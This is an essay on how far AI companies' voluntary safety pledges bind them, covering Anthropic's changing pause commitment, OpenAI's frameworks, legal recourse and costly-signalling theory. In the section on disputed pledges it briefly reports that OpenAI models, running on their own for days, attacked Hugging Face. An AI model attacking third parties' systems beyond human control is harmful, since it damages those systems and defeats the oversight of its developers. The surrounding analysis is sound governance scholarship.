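# Making AI companies' safety commitments meaningful: intentions, binding pledges and legal recourse

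## What AI companies have pledged and who could hold them to it

Companies that build advanced AI models have published many promises about how they will test, secure, release or hold back those models. Most of these promises are voluntary, meaning that no law required them when they were made, and the company can usually rewrite them. In May 2024, for example, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, archived by AGORA). If one of these companies found that a new model exceeded its threshold and released it anyway, what would happen, and to whom?

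The pledge contains no penalty and sets up no body to judge a breach, so any consequence would have to come from outside it. A regulator might treat the broken promise as a deceptive statement, employees might resign, and investors might sell their shares or sue. Most of the leading developers are American, so US law largely determines whether regulators, employees or investors could go to court.

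### Joint pledges to governments

Before the Seoul pledge, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the commitments under safety, security and trust.

Under safety, the companies agreed to red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, both in-house and with outside experts. The tests were to cover bias, hacking, self-replication, control of physical systems, and help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The companies also agreed to share information about risks with one another and with governments. Under security, they agreed to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a trained model) and to reward outsiders who report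 flaws. Under trust, they agreed to mark AI-made images and sound so users can recognise them, publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model, prioritise research on societal risks, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these commitments are far easier for an outsider to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company published a report alongside a new model, and researchers have since scored the companies on such points. But it would be hard to show that a company had broken its promise to support "generally" the work of its trust and safety teams. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful overall than anything on the market in July 2023, when GPT-4 was among the strongest. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues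 came into force. None of the eight commitments obliges a company to hold back a model that does badly in its tests. The announcement also contained no enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*.

The Seoul pledge, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, covers models whose risks prove too high. Its signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy the model at all. They also agreed to publish these plans in a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

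However, the text leaves companies a good deal of room. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". A company may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The signatories also wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future", in which case they would publish an update and explain the reasons. Read literally, this would let a company close to its threshold raise it, explain why, and stay within the pledge.

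### Frameworks, charters and personal promises

A safety framework is a company's published policy linking what its models can do to the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework.

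A framework is usually more detailed than a joint pledge and easier to change. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a living document, and the changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Legislators have since adopted the idea, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

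A founding charter is further from daily practice, since it sets out what an organisation exists to do. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI here means, roughly, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also opens with the company's broader mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A breach of such a broad aim would be hard to prove. The promise to stop competing is more definite, although OpenAI would presumably decide which rival qualified.

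Some chief executives make pledges personally. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators into the company. Nolan (2026) reported this arrangement on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the evaluators would have the same access as employees and could check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied on X that his company would do the same. A promise in a post is as public as a signed policy, but it tends to omit the details needed to show that the company broke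 it, such as who the evaluators are and what they may publish.

### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments: if a model has a certain capability, the company will have a certain safeguard in place or delay.

The framework starts with a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's current policy is that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The company then runs tests, called evaluations, to find out whether a new model has reached the threshold. If it has, the framework calls for particular safeguards. For this threshold, Anthropic lists filters on the model's inputs and outputs, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, continued red-teaming, payments to outsiders who find ways round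 the defences, and security measures for the weights. If the safeguards are not ready, the framework calls for a pause.

OpenAI went through much of this sequence in 2026 with a model called Astra. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold, and would keep many research workloads paused until they met a tougher security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model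 OpenAI had placed at that level, which required stronger safeguards.

The stage at which a safeguard applies also matters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate measures for research, internal use and public release. The company confines models to isolated computing environments during research, and tests and monitors their behaviour when it uses them internally. A pledge that mentions only release does not restrict what a company does in the two earlier stages.

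The chief weakness of the design is that the same company writes the threshold, runs the test, judges the safeguards and decides on the pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself has argued that its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very costly safeguards or even a halt. The pause is also the step that costs a company most, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

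### Who might act on a broken pledge

Eight groups have some means of responding. The right-hand column below shows only what the law allows in principle, and each kind of action has its own obstacles.

| Who | Without going to law | Through the law, in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Complain, or buy elsewhere | Sue over a false statement that led them to buy |
| Donors | Stop giving | Sue over conditions attached to a gift, or ask a state attorney general to act |
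| Employees | Object, resign, speak out | Report the company to a regulator |
| Investors | Sell, or vote against directors | Sue over false statements that affected the price they paid |
| Competitors | Publicise the breach, recruit unhappy staff | Sue over false advertising |
| The public | Complain, press politicians for rules | Sue if the company's carelessness injured them |
| Federal regulators | Ask questions, issue warnings | Investigate, seek orders, in some cases fine |
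| State attorneys general | Ask questions, issue warnings | Sue under consumer-protection law, supervise charities |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, is the obvious federal regulator to hold AI companies to their pledges. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the FTC has treated a company's failure to keep its public promises as a possible violation. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, adds that a company that has promised to test its models and report the results will generate documents that the agency can use as evidence. An awkward consequence is that the FTC has less evidence to use against a company that promises nothing.

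A pledge that nobody can enforce directly may still matter to people injured by an AI system. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, as Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Once a safeguard has become common practice in the industry, perhaps because several companies pledged to adopt it, a company that skipped it will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

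Employees have sometimes won commitments without going to court, but they have not always been able to keep them in place. Google's staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a US military AI programme, and the company announced that it would no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford notes that Google later dismissed employees who protested against a contract with Israel. In early 2025 the company withdrew its 2018 commitment, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

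Staff can also influence companies through recruitment. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He maintains that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice, though he is not a neutral source. Zvi, who quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effect is usually good but worries that candidates may name a practice because they want to seem a good fit. Resignations can also draw attention. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 with making safety concerns mainstream.

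Investors in Anthropic gained a stronger position on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on Nasdaq. Before the listing, the company had to file a prospectus, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports that the prospectus already mentioned a decision to delay training a new model by more than a month. The author distrusts most of what Anthropic announces about its own caution but, because of that legal risk, accepts that the company did delay something.

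### Four questions to ask of a pledge

How much any of these groups can do depends on whether the company promised anything, whether outsiders can detect a breach, who can act on it, and what the company would lose.

Establishing what a company has promised is often harder than it looks. In February 2026 safety experts alleged that OpenAI had released a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required once a model reached "high" cybersecurity risk. The safeguards were meant to protect against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. OpenAI answered that they applied only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, which this one had not shown it could do. The dispute was therefore more about what OpenAI had promised than about what it had done. It resumed in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company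 that hosts AI models for other developers. Those models had reportedly run on their own for days, which would seem to meet even OpenAI's reading of the requirement, as Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) observed.

Detecting a broken pledge depends on what people outside the company can see. Amodei wrote in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. Evaluators with an employee's access could settle the matter if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

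A person who detects a breach may be unable to sue over it. In the United States, a person needs standing to sue, which means having suffered the kind of harm that entitles them to bring the case. A citizen who is merely alarmed that a company released a dangerous model will normally lack standing. A regulator does not need to have been harmed, but it may choose not to act.

Wildeford says a company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment at any time, for any reason, with minimal immediate repercussions. But he thinks the threat of public anger and government action gives companies a real incentive to keep their word, though only while governments and the public are paying attention.

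## Intention, policy, promise and legal duty

Wildeford says a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment whenever it likes, which raises the question of what it committed to. A company that says it will pause work on a dangerous model can use the same words to forecast its own behaviour, report a plan, describe an internal rule or make a promise. People who argue about whether the company later broke a promise often disagree about which of these it was doing.

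### One sentence in five forms

A prediction is a claim about what will happen. A statement of intention reports what the speaker now plans to do and leaves the speaker free to change the plan. A standing policy is a rule that an organisation adopts for a class of future decisions, and it stays in force until the organisation amends it. A promise gives someone else a claim that the speaker cannot cancel alone. A legal duty comes from a statute, a contract or a court order, and a court or regulator can enforce it.

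The table shows one sentence about pausing in each form. In every row, "carrying on" means that the company keeps training a model that has crossed the threshold, even though the safeguards are not ready.

| Form | The sentence | What would make it false | What would break it | Whom a breach wrongs | Who may release the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "We expect that we will pause if a model crosses the threshold before its safeguards are ready." | Carrying on | Nothing: a forecast can only turn out wrong | Nobody | Nobody needs to |
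| Statement of intention | "We plan to pause if..." | Having no such plan at the time of speaking | Nothing: the company may change the plan | Nobody | The company itself |
| Standing policy | "Our policy is to pause if..." | Having no such rule in force | Carrying on while the rule stands | Staff and directors who work by the rule; outsiders only if the company also gave them an assurance | Whoever may amend the rule, usually the board |
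| Promise | "We promise you that we will pause if..." | Nothing, since it is not a report, though it can be insincere | Carrying on without release | The person who received the promise | That person |
| Legal duty | "The developer shall pause if..." | The absence of any such law, contract or order | Carrying on | The other party to the contract, or the public | The other party, or the legislature, court or regulator with power to waive it |

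Suppose a company has said it will pause training if a model crosses a certain threshold. A model crosses it on Monday, with safeguards months away and a rival close behind, and on Tuesday the company is still training. If the company had only predicted a pause, it was wrong. If it had stated an intention, it has changed its mind, but the earlier statement is still true provided the company really had the plan. If pausing was its policy, it has broken that policy unless the board amended it before Tuesday. If it had promised to pause, the board could not cancel the promise, because the claim belongs to someone else. The board could not cancel a legal duty either, and for breaching one the company may face a penalty as well as a complaint.

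A company that says it plans to pause when it has no such plan deceives its audience, even if it later does pause.

In an October 2024 review, still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its RSP. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months. A company may break its own policy, excuse the breach and relax the rule, but a person to whom it had promised evaluations every three months could have objected to each step.

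### Where intending ends and promising begins

Philosophers of language and ethics have both tried to say what a promise adds to an intention. John Searle's 1975 taxonomy of speech acts classed promises as commissives, utterances that commit the speaker to a future course of action. It classed predictions and reports as assertives, which describe how things are or will be. Searle was revising an earlier list by J. L. Austin, and he removed "intend" from its commissive verbs. Someone who says "I intend to pause" describes a state of mind, while someone who says "I promise to pause" takes on an obligation by saying so. Searle had made taking on this obligation the essential condition of promising in *Speech Acts* (1969). A speaker can also promise without using the word, and "We commit to pause" would ordinarily be enough.

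T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), paid more attention to the listener. He argued that a promise obliges the speaker because the speaker has deliberately assured the listener of something the listener wanted to be sure of, and both of them know it. The speaker must then do it unless the listener agrees otherwise or some special justification applies.

Scanlon also described weaker duties that can arise without a promise. People should take care not to create false expectations that others will rely on and suffer losses as a result. Someone who has created such an expectation, even carelessly, should take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning may be enough. A warning does not normally discharge a promise, because a person who wanted assurance wanted the thing done and would not be satisfied with timely notice that it would not happen.

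These weaker duties matter for company pledges, many of which fall somewhere between a plan and a promise. They also help with a problem that promises between two people do not have. A company usually makes its pledge to the public at large, so if the pledge is a promise, it is hard to say who could release the company from it, and the company may end up deciding for itself.

### How the pause pledge changed

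Anthropic's pledge to pause moved through several of these forms in less than three years. The first RSP, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a package of safeguards for models of a given capability. Its central sentence was worded as a promise. Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or to hold back new ones, if its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reprints the sentence as quoted by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher.

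The 2023 policy contained a narrow exception. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI itself would help with the defence. An ordinary commercial rival with weaker safeguards would not have met that description.

The second version took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic opened it by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with the same words. The exception was broader than before, because it no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. Under clause 7.1.7, as Mowshowitz reports it, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer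 passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total danger. In return, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, who say the clause is in a footnote, conclude that it made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle.

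METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had recommended an escape clause of this kind in 2023, on stricter terms. A developer would first have to exhaust the other ways of preventing the danger, then tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of such policies and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, quotes the recommendation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

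Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite dated 24 February 2026, drops the general pledge to pause. The company presents the strongest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both dependent on where its competitors stand. Anthropic's announcement of the change (2026) described the RSP as a "voluntary framework", a more modest label than "public commitment".

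One sentence in the new policy weakens the argument that the change was a clarification. Anthropic wrote that its previous policy had committed it to reducing risk to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Many outsiders had understood the old pledge that way, but the description is not quite accurate, because clause 7.1.7 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in response to other developers' behaviour.

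After readers pointed out unclear wording, Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. Any company has that freedom. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in cases that its competitor clauses did not cover. This is at most a statement that Anthropic intends to consider pausing, so the company could seriously consider a pause for a week, carry on training, and still have done what it said.

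### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and published his defence of it the day it came out. Critics replied in the comments, and Mowshowitz later collected part of the exchange. The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests.

Both accept that Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy. Karnofsky points out that the company had also specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and was among the sharpest critics, concedes that Anthropic's exact words always allowed revision.

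They disagree about how large a revision those words covered. The commenter aysja had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure altogether. Karnofsky replied that other major projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed to a policy that could change only in its details. Another commenter answered that walking back safety commitments is not the same as departing from a project's first plan.

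The escape clause does not settle this point in Anthropic's favour, because the company did not use it. In version 3.0, Anthropic described the danger of one developer pausing while less careful ones raced ahead, but said this situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped the pledge under its general power to amend the policy. Karnofsky considered waiting until Anthropic had to invoke the clause, but decided against it because he thought staff would struggle to follow two incompatible plans in the meantime. He also feared that other companies would learn from a last-minute escape that they could scrap such pledges as soon as they became inconvenient.

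Karnofsky concedes much of the next premise, which concerns what Anthropic led people to believe. He writes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and committing to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Habryka goes further, saying that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way. He adds that some of them said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

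Habryka's best written evidence is a comment by Hubinger on the 2023 policy. A critic had complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger replied that the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pausing were very clear, quoted the sentence about pausing, and called the criticism lazy. In 2026 he defended the comment as a description of what the conditions were. He said he had not been discussing whether Anthropic might change them, and agreed that it might.

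Habryka answered that a person who can change a commitment at any time has not committed to anything. In his analogy, a LessWrong user asks whether the site might pass private messages to third parties. The operator points to a privacy policy that commits the site never to do so, and scolds the user for not having read it. A week later the operator uses a clause that permits changes to the policy, hands over the messages, and explains that the earlier answer described only what the policy said at the time.

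The analogy works well against Hubinger's defence. The word "actually" suggests the critic was asking what Anthropic would do, and an answer about what a document said was bound to reassure people about the company's conduct. The analogy fits Anthropic's later behaviour less closely, because the imaginary operator hands over the messages without warning, whereas Anthropic announced its change before any model had forced it to choose between pausing and carrying on.

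Anthropic also appears to have withdrawn one of Hubinger's own examples, a commitment to work out, by the time it reached the third safety level, the conditions that would halt scaling after it. The commitment it withdrew in March 2025 was to define the evaluations for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. In the changelog to version 3.4, the company explains that this would have added unnecessary complexity. Anthropic activated its third-level protections in May 2025.

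Whether anyone relied on the pledge is harder to establish. Aysja says that many people did, and that some made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in such claims, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who made important plans as a result. He had mostly seen people cite Hubinger's comment. The public record partly supports him. Habryka describes the occasions and subjects of his conversations but mostly leaves out the names, and apart from Hubinger's comment, the evidence is largely critics' recollections. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he had never trusted the policy at all, so on Scanlon's account he had received no assurance for Anthropic to withdraw.

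Mowshowitz and Habryka both think that a good reason for dropping the pledge would not excuse Anthropic for breaking it. Mowshowitz says Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, was right to admit it, and should still bear the consequences, even if dropping the promises was the right decision. Habryka calls the old policy obviously unworkable and says Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants people to hold the company to account for breaking its promises. Neither asks Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would.

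An everyday example makes this last position more plausible. A man who promises to meet a friend but instead drives an injured stranger to hospital has done the right thing, and he still owes his friend an explanation. If he keeps breaking promises for reasons like this, his friends will stop relying on him. Much the same has happened to Anthropic. Mowshowitz now reads its remaining pledges as statements of intent and leaves readers to decide how much to trust the company's leaders.

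Robert Long, who also took part in the discussion, thinks the dispute is partly about what "commitment" means. He also thinks that anyone who calls the RSP a commitment should either have fought the change or should now say openly that "we decided to break our commitment". Anthropic itself chose the word and used it for more than two years.

### Whether a right to revise cancels a promise

The answer depends on whether a company has reserved the right to change its pledge only after giving notice, only for reasons it stated in advance, or whenever it pleases.

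A commitment that can be revised after notice is still a real promise. A tenant who may leave on two months' notice has still promised two months' rent. Similarly, a company could promise to pause unless it had announced six months earlier that it no longer followed the rule. This would obligate the company for at least six months at a time, and employees, customers and governments could use the notice period to respond. Anthropic's amendment procedure doesn't require advance notice. Under version 3.0, the company must publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so a change can take effect on the day the public first hears of it.

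Even so, the February 2026 announcement served as a kind of notice, since it came before any pause was required. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for this, saying that openly breaking a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. In Scanlon's terms, the announcement may have satisfied the duty to warn people who were relying on a false expectation, but it came too late to help anyone who had already spent years at the company because of the pledge.

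A promise that a company may revise for stated reasons is conditional, and its value depends on how narrow those reasons are and who decides whether they apply. The 2023 policy let Anthropic depart from its commitments only in an emergency, so relaxing its restrictions because a rival was winning customers would have been a breach. The 2024 clause covered a much wider range of events, though not all, and imposed duties on Anthropic if it used the clause. Under both versions, Anthropic would have been the first to judge whether its reasons qualified.

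It matters whether a company gives its reasons for changing a commitment beforehand or when it makes the change. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic decided that its third-level security standard need not withstand sophisticated insiders. Until then, it had excluded only highly sophisticated, state-controlled insiders. It explained that the standard's main purpose did not require protection against either group, since few employees could steal a model. The explanation may well be sound, but Anthropic put the third-level protections into effect that month, and outsiders could see only that it had eased a requirement at about the time it had to meet it.

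If a company can revise a commitment at will, the commitment binds it to very little. No conduct could break a pledge such as "We will pause unless we decide not to", so it is a statement of intention worded as a promise. Contract law treats illusory promises similarly.

Karnofsky objects that "revise anytime" does not describe what happened. He began pressing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year of difficult work. That is good evidence that revising the policy was slow and laborious, but it does not show that Anthropic had a duty to anyone to delay, since the obstacles were inside the company and no outsider could have prevented the change.

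The amendment procedure creates one modest obligation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to look after the public interest. The company then publishes the new text and records what has changed. A pledge to pause with such a procedure roughly means "We will pause, or we will first change this rule in public." Anthropic kept that pledge by changing the text first. It would have broken the pledge if it had trained a model past a threshold, without the safeguards, while the old text was in force.

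So the written policy gives only weak support to the charge that Anthropic broke a promise. Habryka's principle weakens the charge further. If a commitment that its maker can change at any time is not a commitment, the RSP contained none for Anthropic to break. Critics can more fairly complain that Anthropic called a revisable policy a commitment and put that word at the front, where most readers would see it.

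The charge is stronger for the spoken assurances. Habryka says that employees told him he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. Someone who asks whether a company will really pause, and is told that it will, has received an assurance in Scanlon's sense, and that assurance does not include a revision procedure nobody mentioned. If Habryka's account is accurate, Anthropic's staff promised some people more than the company had put in writing, and Anthropic cannot answer those people's grievance by pointing to the amendment procedure. Anthropic could still reply that the employees were not speaking for the company, but that reply would be weaker if they were, as Habryka describes them, senior people who had drafted the policy.

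### The belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier

Unlike the pause pledge, which was written down, the belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities seems to have spread mainly through conversation. Ruben Bloom recalls employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic "commits to not push the frontier", as a reason to worry less about the company's part in the AI race. Mowshowitz remembers many people saying similar things, "with various wordings and degrees of commitment attached", and says he believed it himself. By April 2026 he considered the model Claude Opus 4.6 and the programming tool Claude Code to be very clearly the frontier. He and others heard in reply that Anthropic had never promised not to push it.

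Without an agreed wording, it is difficult to say whether that reply is correct. Pushing the frontier could mean releasing a model better than any rival's, building one and keeping it private, or publishing research that helps everyone to advance. It is equally unclear whether the company made a promise or only stated an intention. "We don't plan to be first" states an intention, and a company that honestly changes its plans has not broken a promise. After several retellings, the same remark could become "they have committed not to be first", and Mowshowitz accepts that something like this may have happened. Habryka says that most of the evidence for a promise is private. When he accused Anthropic of breaking one, many of its employees disputed the accusation.

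Long says the belief did not strictly follow from Anthropic's official position, but that the company gave that impression and benefited from it. Scanlon's weaker duties fit this description better than the idea of a broken promise does, because they can apply even if nobody at Anthropic said "promise" or "commit". Whether Anthropic breached them depends on whether it knew, or should have known, that people were making serious decisions based on a false expectation, and whether it took reasonable steps to correct that expectation. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic should certainly have known, that people were making major life decisions and choosing whether to support the company, and that he saw no sign of anyone correcting the record. If he is right, Anthropic was already at fault while its models still trailed its rivals' models, because a correction would have been most useful then.

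According to Habryka, when he pressed employees about the frontier, they contrasted any vague promises on that subject with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment. People who felt let down over the frontier thus heard that the pause pledge was the one to rely on. That helps to explain the bitterness of 2026, when Bloom compared the two and said that the RSP had caved too. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy but, like Mowshowitz on the frontier, they complain that many people thought the pause pledge was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Anthropic could have done so in a sentence or two, but it had a reason not to, since a correction would probably have lost it some recruits and some goodwill among people worried about AI.

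## What makes a pledge credible when no court enforces it

People who made plans around Anthropic's pledge to pause had to judge for themselves whether the company would keep it. Economists and political scientists have studied similar problems in hiring, wage talks and nuclear deterrence, where one side must decide whether to believe what the other says about itself. Much of their work examines what a speaker would lose by making a statement they did not mean.

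### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not in itself leave the speaker worse off. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm that must place a new employee, Sally, in one of two jobs, one suited to able people and the other to less able people. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, the firm can ask how able she is, because she has no reason to lie. But if the job for able people pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will say she is able, and the firm will learn nothing from her answer.

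A company that says it takes safety seriously is closer to the second Sally. Careful and careless developers both want regulators, customers and recruits to think them careful, so both will say they are. But their interests partly align with the public's, since no developer wants its model to cause a catastrophe. Farrell and Rabin also describe a middle case, in which Sally would like to exaggerate a little but could not cope with a job far beyond her. Her employer can then learn something from rough statements, even though it could not trust precise ones. Similarly, a general statement about safety may be some evidence that a company is not indifferent to it, but it is little guide to how much profit the company would give up.

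### Tying hands and sinking costs

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked how people can make a statement believable when the listener knows they have a reason to bluff. One of his answers was that they can change their own incentives so that the statement becomes true. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to convince the seller that he will not go above $16,000. He bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than that. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by limiting his own choices, provided the seller can see the bet and nobody can cancel it.

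People can also stake their reputation on a pledge. Schelling pointed out that this works only if the public learns both what they said and what they did. He added that an available "out" weakens a commitment. Both problems affect many safety frameworks, because companies test models and make decisions about them largely in private, and can amend the framework.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways national leaders can make their intentions believable. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to be worse off later if they back down, for instance by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. They sink costs when they accept a loss immediately, for instance by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands. Fearon acknowledged that the model's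 reasoning for ruling out bluffing does not hold in every real case.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states avoid binding commitments for fear of being dragged into the wrong war, and make flexible ones instead. AI companies seem to have a comparable fear that they will pause while less careful rivals carry on. If so, sincere companies will want escape clauses as much as insincere ones do. An escape clause by itself is then weak evidence of bad faith, though it still makes the pledge less reliable.

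Safety pledges are also harder to keep than the threats Schelling studied. A threat that works never has to be carried out, and his house buyer never pays the $5,000 if his commitment works. But a company that pledges to pause, however sincerely, has to pause and accept the losses whenever a model crosses the threshold too early.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is a statement or act that informs outsiders because it would be too costly for an insincere speaker to copy. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types of costly signal differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining these two distinctions gives four types. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the four types to AI.

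| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | How later conduct affects the cost | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only after backing down | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | The sender cannot recover the money | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, often repeatedly | The sender pays whether or not anyone issues a challenge | Continuing verification of AI systems, or tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
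| Reducible costs | At the start | The sender can earn the cost back by following through | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

A single act can involve more than one kind of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance an instalment cost. A company that builds a testing laboratory and staffs it for ten years would incur both. The CSET brief also counts Anthropic's delay in releasing its first Claude model as an instalment cost. Anthropic held the model back until another company had released a comparable product, and so gave up revenue it could not recover.

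Quek tested how believable people found each kind of signal. For sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands, only high-cost signals were more convincing than free ones. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. These experiments concerned international relations, so they are only suggestive for companies, but they give some reason to doubt that a small expense, such as a signing ceremony, adds much credibility to an otherwise free pledge.

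The first row of the table needs a qualification. A public commitment to test models ties a company's hands, and is therefore credible, only if somebody would notice a missing test and penalize the company for it.

### Illustration 1: how much a pledge reveals

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 200 AI companies are serious about safety, and outsiders can't tell which. A pledge is easy to make, so 90 of the serious companies make one, and so do 80 of the others. Since 90 of the 170 companies that pledged are serious, learning that a company has pledged raises a listener's estimate that it is serious only from 50% to about 53%.

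Now suppose the pledge requires something expensive, such as giving up a year's revenue from any model that fails its tests. The same 90 serious companies make it, but only 20 of the unserious ones do. About 82% of the companies that pledge (90 of 110) are then serious. Silence also becomes stronger evidence that a company is unserious. Under the free pledge, 33% of the silent companies (10 of 30) were serious, but under the expensive one only 11% (10 of 90) are.

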